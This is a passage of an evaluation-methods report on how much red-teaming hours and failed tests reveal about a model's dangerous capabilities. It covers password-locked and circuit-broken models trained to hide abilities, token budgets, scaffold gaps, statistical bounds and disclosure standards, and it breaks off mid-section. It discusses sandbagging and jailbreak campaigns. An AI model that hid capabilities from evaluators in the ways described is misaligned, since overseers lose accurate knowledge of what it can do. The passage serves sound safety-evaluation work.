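Several biases inflate the large figures. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique works best. Some of the larger models had received too little training for their size, which made them easy to beat, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models. If extra training hardly helps on a test, any technique that does help will seem to be worth an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues calculated one gain of 1.2 million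 times, and they considered some of these results implausible. They had little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall pattern.

The figure is also a weak guide to how much a test in 2026 would miss. Davidson and colleagues compared models with and without each technique, but developers now build many of these techniques into the models they release. For example, a reasoning model works through problems step by step without being prompted to, so a tester gets that gain without extra work. The gains probably don't multiply either, because Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when someone applies several techniques to the same task.

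The cost estimates may have held up better. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, so someone without the money to train a leading model might easily afford to improve one.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Since nobody knows an ordinary model's true maximum, some researchers teach a model to hide an ability and then check which techniques recover it.

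Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the same model's score with the password. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks included programming, mathematics, finding the flaw in a piece of code and answering multiple-choice questions.

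On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one recognisable group of problems also improved performance on others, and unlocking one skill could unlock another that had a different password.

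The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but never reached its own full ability, however many examples were used. Without good demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues could still recover most of the performance through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a grader accepts, but only if they could reliably recognise a good answer and the model's initial performance wasn't too poor.

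Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the hidden abilities harder to recover by adding circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing in chosen situations. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting techniques such as giving solved examples still recovered the ability, and combinations of techniques did better than single ones. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, didn't work. On open-ended programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' hidden abilities. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

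These experiments suggest that a team that only writes prompts could work for a very long time and still miss an ability that someone else could recover with a few good examples and an afternoon of fine-tuning. They also suggest that prompting is least reliable on open-ended tasks, which are closer than multiple-choice questions to what a weapon-maker would want help with.

But a password-locked model is an artificial case. The researchers trained the model to hide its abilities with fairly little training, so a little more may undo the hiding more easily than it would bring out an ability the model has never had a use for. Like Barnett and Thiergart, Greenblatt and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning will reliably reveal abilities that no human can demonstrate. This kind of fine-tuning also doesn't show how much a model would gain from better tools or a better scaffold.

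### Larger token budgets

When METR ran its experiment, giving an agent more than 500,000 tokens barely improved its results. This changed with the models of late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that allowed each attempt 50 million tokens, 100 times METR's limit. The security company Irregular ran similar tests on its own tasks. Newer models kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

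Success rose by about the same number of points each time AISI doubled the budget, so each further gain of that size requires adding as much budget as was already in use. A run at the 50-million limit cost only around $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60. The expense comes from repeating many tasks many times.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. They gave the models far more tokens than each benchmark's typical budget and measured how much this improved performance.

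| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
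| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is little more than one extra problem solved. The small gains in software mostly reflect the generous budgets people already use to test those skills. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measured from a lower starting point and found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

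This doesn't explain HealthBench, where the typical budget is tiny and increasing it more than 600-fold had almost no effect. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying out an attack. Advice about a laboratory procedure is more like medical advice, since the model can't run the experiment to check its answer. Longer runs may therefore add less in biology than in hacking, except where the task is computational and software can check the result.

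Feedback made a large difference even within a single benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit one answer after another. Scores rose 25.2 points when they told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller gain is a generous estimate, because the scoring counted a question as solved if any of the model's answers was correct.

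The gap in hacking is large when measured in task length. AISI estimated that the best models complete tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate with 50 million. This seems to be because longer tasks take more tokens, from thousands for something a person could do in a minute to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

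Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the budget fixed, perhaps to keep scores comparable, will probably miss more of its models' capabilities with each release.

Nobody knows where the improvement stops for the strongest models. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, its performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. A later version's performance leveled off before that limit on one of the networks, after it had completed most of the steps on average.

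### One model, two scaffolds

Changing a few settings can produce a large gap. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, normally tests every model in the same scaffold, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It now also reports results with a second scaffold that uses features each developer has designed for its own models. For OpenAI's models, this scaffold preserves hidden reasoning between steps and summarises the history when it gets long.

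GPT-6 Astra did far better with the second scaffold at every level of reasoning effort, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |

More reasoning partly made up for the lost memory, but the standard scaffold still trailed far behind even at the maximum setting. The better result was also cheaper, costing about $17,000 at the maximum setting compared with $26,000. A tester who saw only the standard results might have concluded that Astra needed more computing, rather than a scaffold that kept its earlier reasoning.

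GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown the same pattern. It scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, and OpenAI got 38.3% in its own run by switching on the two features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if any customer can use them and nobody built them for the benchmark.

GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by November 2026 (ARC Prize, *Results*), but only with the special set-up (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. The gap of about 30 points is smaller than GPT-6 Astra's, but this is weak evidence that elicitation now matters less, because the score with the special set-up had almost no room to rise and the standard score did.

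ARC Prize presents the two scaffolds as serving different purposes. The standard one allows a fair comparison between companies. The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker will use whatever features the developer offers.

### Why some gaps are small and others large

The quality of the starting set-up explains much of the variation. METR gained only 8 points on GPT-4 because OpenAI had already done most of the elicitation, and anyone testing the raw model would have missed far more. The same seems to have happened with scaffolds for software engineering. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds beat a simple one by almost 40% on a standard benchmark, but by 2025 AISI saw signs that the difference was shrinking. It couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy.

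A test can be too hard to show an elicitation gap, as well as too easy. On the 20-hour network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within the token budget, apparently because the later steps were too hard for it even with more tokens. A small gap on a very hard test is therefore weak evidence that the next model's gap will also be small, since that model may be just capable enough to benefit from extra tokens.

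The last factor is how far a task is from what the developer has optimised the model for. Companies work hard to make their models good at programming, so an ordinary set-up already elicits much of that ability. They have no commercial reason to make a model good at planning a biological attack, and they train it to refuse. This is a reason to expect larger gaps in dangerous biology than in software, although the lack of quick feedback may limit what longer runs add. No comparable measurement for open-ended biology work seems to be public, so any estimate of that gap is a guess.

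No published study appears to convert hours of testing into points of the gap closed. In the closest example, AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold for hacking tasks and gained nearly 10 points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate, so skilled work can partly replace computing. But AISI doesn't say how many people took part, so the total could be about 80 hours for one person working full-time or about 800 for a team of ten.

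Even if the headcount were known, the gain per unit of labour wouldn't carry over to other tests. METR gained 8 points from scaffolds that reflected about a year of progress, while changing two settings raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points. A useful study would measure how scores change with labour, as AISI has done with tokens. Several teams would work on the same model, record their best score at the end of each day and plot the scores against the hours spent. If scores were still rising on the last day, the teams would know they had stopped too soon.

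## What a failure to find a capability rules out

When every attempt in a test fails, readers have no score to track as testers do more work. They can still calculate what the failures rule out, but they need the number of independent trials, which hours and headcount don't give. Trials are independent if the outcome of each doesn't depend on the others.

### The zero-success bound

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, so it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the success rate at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

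(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would make the run of failures even less likely. For n above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Doctors have long used this "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without one can rule out a complication rate well above 3%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%.

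The same calculation applies to ChatGPT agent, which failed 16 attempts at a simulated network and later succeeded in 1 of 30. After the 16 failures, the upper bound on its success rate was about 17%. If the true rate was 1 in 30, the agent had about a 58% chance of failing all 16 attempts.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of this run if the true rate is 1 in 30 |
|---|---|---|
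| 1 | 95% | 97% |
| 5 | 45% | 84% |
| 16 | 17% | 58% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 520 | 0.57% | Almost zero |

If the true success rate was 1 in 30, even the 30-attempt retest had a 36% chance of finding nothing, and OpenAI would have needed 89 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. That rate is very uncertain, since one success in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 17%.

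The confidence intervals in the GPT-5 system card can be misleading when every attempt fails. OpenAI calculates them by bootstrapping: it draws many random samples from the recorded attempts and measures how much the success rate varies between samples. If all the recorded attempts failed, every sample contains only failures, so the interval has zero width. OpenAI warns that its intervals can be too narrow when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

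Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. OpenAI's main measure on the simulated networks is the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. GPT-5's reasoning version failed all 30 of its unaided attempts at each network, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at 9.5% per attempt. But a model with a 9.5% success rate would get in at least once in 12 attempts about 70% of the time. The 30 failures therefore don't rule out that GPT-5 has a better-than-even chance of breaking into one of these networks in 12 attempts.

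The 95% describes the method, which sets the bound too low in at most 5% of tests. It isn't the probability that the true rate is below the bound, because that would also depend on what the reader believed before the test. The guarantee requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, points out the same requirement for a similar test. A team that restarted its count after every success could eventually report 16 straight failures from almost any model.

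### A rare success among many users

A model may give no dangerous answers in testing and many after release, because users make far more attempts than testers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one harmful request in 1,000. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, would miss this 59.4% of the time. If users sent 100,000 such requests, they would get about 100 dangerous answers.

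In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information out of failed attempts by estimating the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if the model's actual answer was harmless. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

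This works only if users' prompts are like the ones in the test. Most of the experiments also measured how likely a model was to write a particular sentence or keyword about a dangerous substance. Helping someone work out why a virology experiment failed is a much harder task, which can't be measured by the probability of one word.

When a task has several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress a failed attempt loses. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 test of two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. In that test, Phuong and colleagues divided a task into four milestones and started each model ten times from each milestone. Each model failed all 40 of its attempts.

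Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts a model could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit was up to 185 attempts if every failure sent the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model kept its progress, because it then no longer needed four successes in a row. A scaffold that saves an agent's work can make the same 40 failures much less reassuring. Both limits rest on the untested assumption that the model does no better from points it reaches by itself than from those the testers prepared.

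### When a hundred attempts are one trial

An expert may send a model a hundred prompts, basing each one on the response to the last. Kaur counts this as one trial. If the expert doesn't know the technique that would have worked, all hundred prompts may fail for that reason. For a second trial, a different person, or an automated attacker with a different random starting point, would have to run the whole campaign again without the first expert's notes.

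A hundred failed prompts give an upper bound of 3% if they count as independent trials, but 95% if they count as a single failed campaign. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to exaggerate their evidence by counting individual prompts as trials. Extra prompts do make the trial more thorough, since a campaign of a hundred is more likely to succeed than a campaign of ten, but they don't add to the number of trials.

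What counts as a trial also depends on the question. ChatGPT agent presumably started afresh on each of its 16 attempts, so these were reasonably independent trials of whether it could succeed in OpenAI's scaffold, but together they were only one trial of whether it could succeed in any scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo's failures with the original CyberSecEval prompt, for example, didn't show that it would fail in Naptime.

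Trials can also be partly dependent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one of them will probably fail on the others. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly results from the same template are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always identical).

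Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts, 25 from each of 20 templates, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 147. If the model fails every prompt, the upper bound rises from about 0.6% to 2%. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be only 20, and the bound would be 14%. Kaur cautions that putting the effective sample size into the formula gives only an approximation, and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

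Developers don't always publish enough for readers to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported responses more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters for someone who sends a prompt once.

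A model may also complete a whole task more often than its success rates on the separate steps suggest, because successes on those steps can be correlated. Suppose a model succeeds at each of two steps 10% of the time. If the successes are independent, it completes both in 1% of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that if both steps depend on the same hidden factor, such as whether the user knows a certain trick, the model could complete both 10% of the time.

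### How likely the testers were to find it

Even a correct count of trials isn't enough, because some tests are much more sensitive than others. When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were and how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. A drug trial without blood tests could enrol thousands of patients and still miss early liver damage.

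Kaur's method takes both into account. It compares a model with elevated risk to one with acceptable risk, but it works the same way for a model that has a capability and one that lacks it. Let q₁ be the chance that one campaign reports a success if the capability is present, and q₀ the chance that it reports one if the capability is absent. These false alarms happen when graders accept a plausible wrong answer, or when an expert tester fills in a missing step without noticing.

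If n independent campaigns all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is:

((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ

The updated odds that the model has the capability are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Someone who started at even odds would now put the chance that the model has the capability at 10%, while someone who started at 90% would come down only to 50%.

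| Type of test | q₁ | q₀ | Trials | A null result divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 520 | 1.3 |
| Fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 4,400 | 9 |
| Campaign that often misses the capability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Campaign with few misses and few false alarms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| Campaign with many false alarms | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 |

Kaur uses such figures to compare a skilled campaign with a passive benchmark. In the example, each benchmark prompt draws a harmful answer from the riskier model one time in 1,000 and from the safer model half as often. About 4,400 prompts would have to produce no harmful answers to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1. These values are illustrative, and Kaur didn't measure them in any real test. If the safer model never gave harmful answers to the benchmark prompts, about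 2,200 would be enough.

A campaign's failure to find a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it if the campaign produces many false alarms, even if it rarely misses a capability. When q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.85, testers usually report success whether or not the model has the capability. The probability that they fail is 0.15 if the model lacks the capability and 0.1 if the model has it. Five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure by the better campaign.

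For most failed searches, though, q₁ matters much more than q₀. When q₀ is 0.1 and q₁ is 0.9, the ratio is 1/9. Reducing q₀ to zero lowers the ratio only to 1/10, while reducing q₁ to 0.5 raises it to 5/9. With a ratio of 5/9, someone who started at even odds would put the chance that the model has the capability at 36%.

A single confirmed success can settle whether a model has a capability, even when several failed campaigns have left the question open. A success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by q₁/q₀, so careful grading makes it far more informative by lowering q₀. If q₁ is 0.9 and careful grading brings q₀ down to 0.01, one success multiplies the odds by 90, while one failure divides them by only 9.9.

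How much evidence a developer needs depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, this regulator should want null results that together divide the odds by at least 100. Two failed campaigns with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 divide the odds by 81, which is not quite enough, and three divide them by 729.

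### Measuring q₁ with a positive control

Testers can't measure q₁ on the model they are assessing, because they don't know whether it has the capability. They need a positive control, a model already known to have it. They can run the same campaign on the control and record how often they find the capability, ideally without knowing which model they are testing. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers find the capability. The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained are one possible design, since the researchers knew which capabilities were hidden in each model.

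Measuring q₁ precisely could take human testers a very long time. If five out of five campaigns find the capability, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55. To show with the same confidence that q₁ is at least 0.9, testers would need 29 successes in 29 campaigns. At 380 hours per campaign, this would take about 11,000 hours, more than twice the total reported for all of GPT-5's red-teaming. Automated attackers could repeat a campaign with much less human labor, but biologists would probably have to accept a rough estimate from a handful of campaigns.

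A positive control's ability can also be easier to bring out than the new model's, as may be true of password-locked models. If the new model is sandbagging and the control isn't, the measured q₁ will be too high and the null result will look stronger than it is.

To measure q₀, testers need a model that lacks the capability. Kaur considers this even harder because they have to be sure the capability is absent. If they can't measure q₀, they can assume a high value, which errs toward giving a null result too little weight.

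### From 380 hours to a number of trials

OpenAI's API campaign shows why total hours are hard to convert into evidence. Suppose its 19 biologists, who shared their discoveries over about 380 hours, had found nothing instead of 46 potential jailbreaks. If they had worked so closely that they were effectively one team, their work would count as one trial, and the upper bound would be 95%. If sharing had made no difference to what each person tried, it would count as 19 trials, and the bound would be about 15%. The true number of trials would probably be between one and 19, and five would give a bound of 45%.

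The 95% bound applies to the chance that another team of 19 would succeed in 380 hours, while the 15% bound applies to the chance that one more biologist would succeed working alone for about 20 hours. If each of 19 independent biologists had a 15% chance, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. So neither calculation rules out a 95% chance that a repeat of the whole campaign would succeed.

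If testers work as hard and as skilfully as an attacker would and find nothing, that result alone is weak evidence that the attacker will fail too. Testers would need 59 independent failures, each as thorough as the attacker's own attempt, to show from failures alone that the attacker's chance of success is below 5%, with 95% confidence. Far fewer campaigns might be enough if a positive control had shown that the testers usually find the capability when it is present.

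Hours affect these calculations only through n and q₁. A developer can spend 380 hours on many short trials or one long trial, and the better choice depends on how hard the capability is to find. The values below are invented and assume no false alarms.

| How testers spend 380 hours | Independent trials | q₁ per trial | A null result divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 people work alone on a capability that usually takes more than 20 hours to find | 19 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
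| One team shares everything and usually finds the capability | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 19 people work alone on a capability that a person often finds within 20 hours | 19 | 0.3 | About 880 |

All three campaigns could truthfully report 19 testers and 380 hours. Having testers work separately is extremely effective when each has a reasonable chance of success, and nearly useless when none has time to get far enough. A difficult virology problem may be closer to the second case, since a tester could spend most of 20 hours just learning how to give the model the right tools.

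The range is even wider for GPT-5, which had more than 400 testers. If all of them had searched for a single capability and found nothing, the upper bound could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 95%.

### Methods nobody tried

These bounds apply only to the procedure the testers used. If 3,000 independent prompts in a chat window all fail, the success rate of prompts like those is probably below 0.1%, but the failures put no limit on what the same model could do after fine-tuning or in a better scaffold. Kaur makes the same point about inputs, noting that a model could be dangerous only on a small group of prompts that testers almost never write but attackers nearly always use.

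Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

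An upper bound isn't an estimate of the success rate, which could be much lower. After ten failures the bound is 26%, even if the model can't do the task at all. Drug regulators have a similar problem when they apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

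No number of failures brings the upper bound on a model's success rate to zero, so testers can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds extremely rarely. How much this matters depends on how much time and money an attempt takes and whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker may be able to run 10,000 attempts automatically and use a program to check which one worked. Someone trying to grow a virus may need weeks to test a single protocol, so a model that is right once in 10,000 attempts would barely help. An upper bound of 1% is therefore much more reassuring for laboratory work than for hacking, although biology testers will find it harder to run the 299 independent trials needed to establish it.

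## What a report should disclose alongside hours

A claim of 5,000 hours by 400 testers doesn't include the number of independent trials or how often testers find a capability that the model has. A developer could publish both, along with other facts that help readers interpret the hours. Most of this information wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

### What each fact adds

The meaning of a score depends on which model version was tested and with what safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers that tested only an earlier version to estimate how its abilities differed from those of the released one. They should also report how much refusals affected the results. Otherwise, a score of 40% could mean that a model got 60% of the questions wrong, or that it refused half of them and got 80% of the rest right.

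A report should also divide the hours by topic, and give the testers' experience with language models as well as their scientific credentials.

Readers need to know the tools, the number of attempts per task and the format of the questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses OpenAI's report on o3 to show why the format matters. On a version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct option per question, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version it recommends, in which a model must pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not how the choice might affect the comparison.

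The most useful addition may be a record of how scores changed as testers did more work. A sample table in STREAM, with invented figures, shows a model scoring 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% when testers also used more computing and took the best of five answers. A reader who saw only the first score would not know that further work had raised it by 16.4 percentage points.

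In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording every change to a test, the reason for it and its effect. The record should include settings the evaluators tried and dropped, so that others can see which obvious improvements they had already considered.

Testers can also push a score too high by repeatedly adjusting their prompts to fit the same questions they report results on. The guide suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. These rules of thumb are hard to apply to small biology tests. A 60-question test would leave only 12 to 18 questions for the final score, enough to detect only a large difference.

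A detection rate on a positive control measures how well the testers' procedure works, which the other facts only help a reader guess.

Readers also need to know which attacker the testers had in mind. Zhang argues that a specific description of the attacker would make tests of different systems easier to compare. The description should include what the attacker could do without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that red-team reports rarely compare what an attacker could do with and without the model, and that the exercises tend to stop once the model produces harmful content, before anyone finds out whether a person could use it.

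### What the existing proposals cover

Three proposals overlap, but none covers everything a reader would need to interpret a total of red-teaming hours.

| Fact | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Kaur's template | International Network's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Model only | Yes |
| Safeguards on or off | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hours | As one way to describe attempts to bypass safeguards | No | No |
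| Expertise | Graders and human comparison groups | No | No |
| Tools and scaffold | Yes | Type of procedure only | Prompts and settings, but not agents' scaffolds |
| Attempts per task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores as effort rises | Results under alternative conditions | No | Effect of each change |
| Detection rate on a control | No | Yes | No |
| Intended attacker | Yes | Yes, through a threat model | Only when choosing a test |

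STREAM and the International Network's guide both exclude red-teaming, so neither formally applies to most of the work behind a figure like 5,000 hours. STREAM is still a good guide to reporting hours. In one of its invented examples, an internal red team spends 240 person-hours over six weeks developing ways around a model's safeguards, then another 12 person-hours on a single test with many refusals. The example also gives the number of techniques of each kind, so a reader learns what the hours produced.

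Kaur's template, which covers red-teaming, has 22 fields, including the number of trials, the number of harmful results and the detection rate, but none for hours, headcount or expertise. Leaving these out is reasonable if someone has measured the detection rate, because hours and expertise matter mainly through their effect on it. Usually nobody has, and then hours and expertise are among the best clues a reader has.

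AISI's elicitation checklist is mainly a guide to running experiments. It covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study and sharing negative results with colleagues so that nobody repeats the work. AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A public report could describe its assumed attacker in those terms.

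### How much developers and researchers disclose

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also helped write STREAM, used it to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM. The grading covered 23 criteria, because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to each other. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one.

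No report met the other seven criteria. These included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Claude's best result was 11 of 23 and Gemini's was 5 of 19.

The gaps affect what readers can conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison favours Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

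Other audits often find important details missing. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Among the academic papers that Gringras and Salahshoor examined, 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the evaluation, and only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. Abstracts are short, but many readers and journalists see nothing else. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% named the model version, 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. They propose a 13-item checklist to address these omissions.

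Readers can also check developers' policies for the kind of attacker their testing is meant to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers on their written commitments to match elicitation to attackers. OpenAI scored highest at 90%, Microsoft and Anthropic scored 75%, and five developers scored 0%. These scores don't show what a company did for a particular model, and OpenAI scored highest despite the gaps in its GPT-5 card.

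### What is safe to publish about biology tests

STREAM's examples of hazardous information include detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon, detailed help with a critical step in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Hours and sample sizes do not resemble any of these. The table applies the distinction to details a biology report might contain.

| Detail | How it could help an attacker | Reasonable treatment |
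|---|---|---|
| Hours, headcount and general credentials | Hardly at all | Publish |
| Attempts per task and number of successes | Hardly at all, if the topic is broad | Publish |
| Detection rate on a control | Very little | Publish the rate but not the hidden skill |
| Types of tools | A little | Publish general types, such as literature search |
| Exact scaffold or fine-tuning data | Someone could copy it | Give to a reviewer |
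| Scores for each stage of making a weapon | They show where the model is most useful | Combine the stages, or give to a reviewer |
| Example question | Depends on the content | Publish with parts removed |
| Prompts, specific topics, full outputs and working jailbreaks | Directly | Give to a reviewer |
| Specific failures | They show where an attacker needs other help | Publish only broad causes |

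Whether a report should name the topics tested depends on how specific they are. "Troubleshooting laboratory work" is general enough to publish, and it helps a reader judge whether the testers had the right skills. Naming a pathogen and the property that testers tried to change is much more dangerous. Even harmless-looking counts can be sensitive when the category is narrow, because an attacker could infer from a high success rate on one unusual technique that the model is worth asking about it.

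An example question is usually still informative after heavy redaction. STREAM gives one with the pathogen, the trait and the genetic changes blacked out. A reader can still see that the question requires a step-by-step procedure and a way to verify the result, which is much harder than recalling a fact. Some developers worry that a published question will end up in a model's training data, but Reed and colleagues think the risk from releasing a single question is much lower than the risk from releasing the whole test.

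Results about safeguards also need some care. OpenAI published the number of potential jailbreaks that biologists found in GPT-5 without explaining how any of them worked. Attackers learn little from the number because they already know that jailbreaks exist. Publishing the methods would be riskier, even after OpenAI had blocked them, because they might work on other companies' models.

STREAM recommends a confidential review for details that should stay private. The developer shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. STREAM then treats the withheld details as disclosed. A useful statement would list the records the reviewers saw, the standard they applied and anything they disagreed with, since only calling the testing "rigorous" would add little.

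The reviewers also need to be free to criticise, because a reader can't put much trust in their approval if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable statement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all 12 developers scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference or suppression, and none scored above 25% for having outsiders vet or contribute to their test protocols. Some developers may allow more in practice than they promise.

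### A bare statement rewritten

Take the statement "More than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming the model." An informative version might look like this, with invented values throughout:

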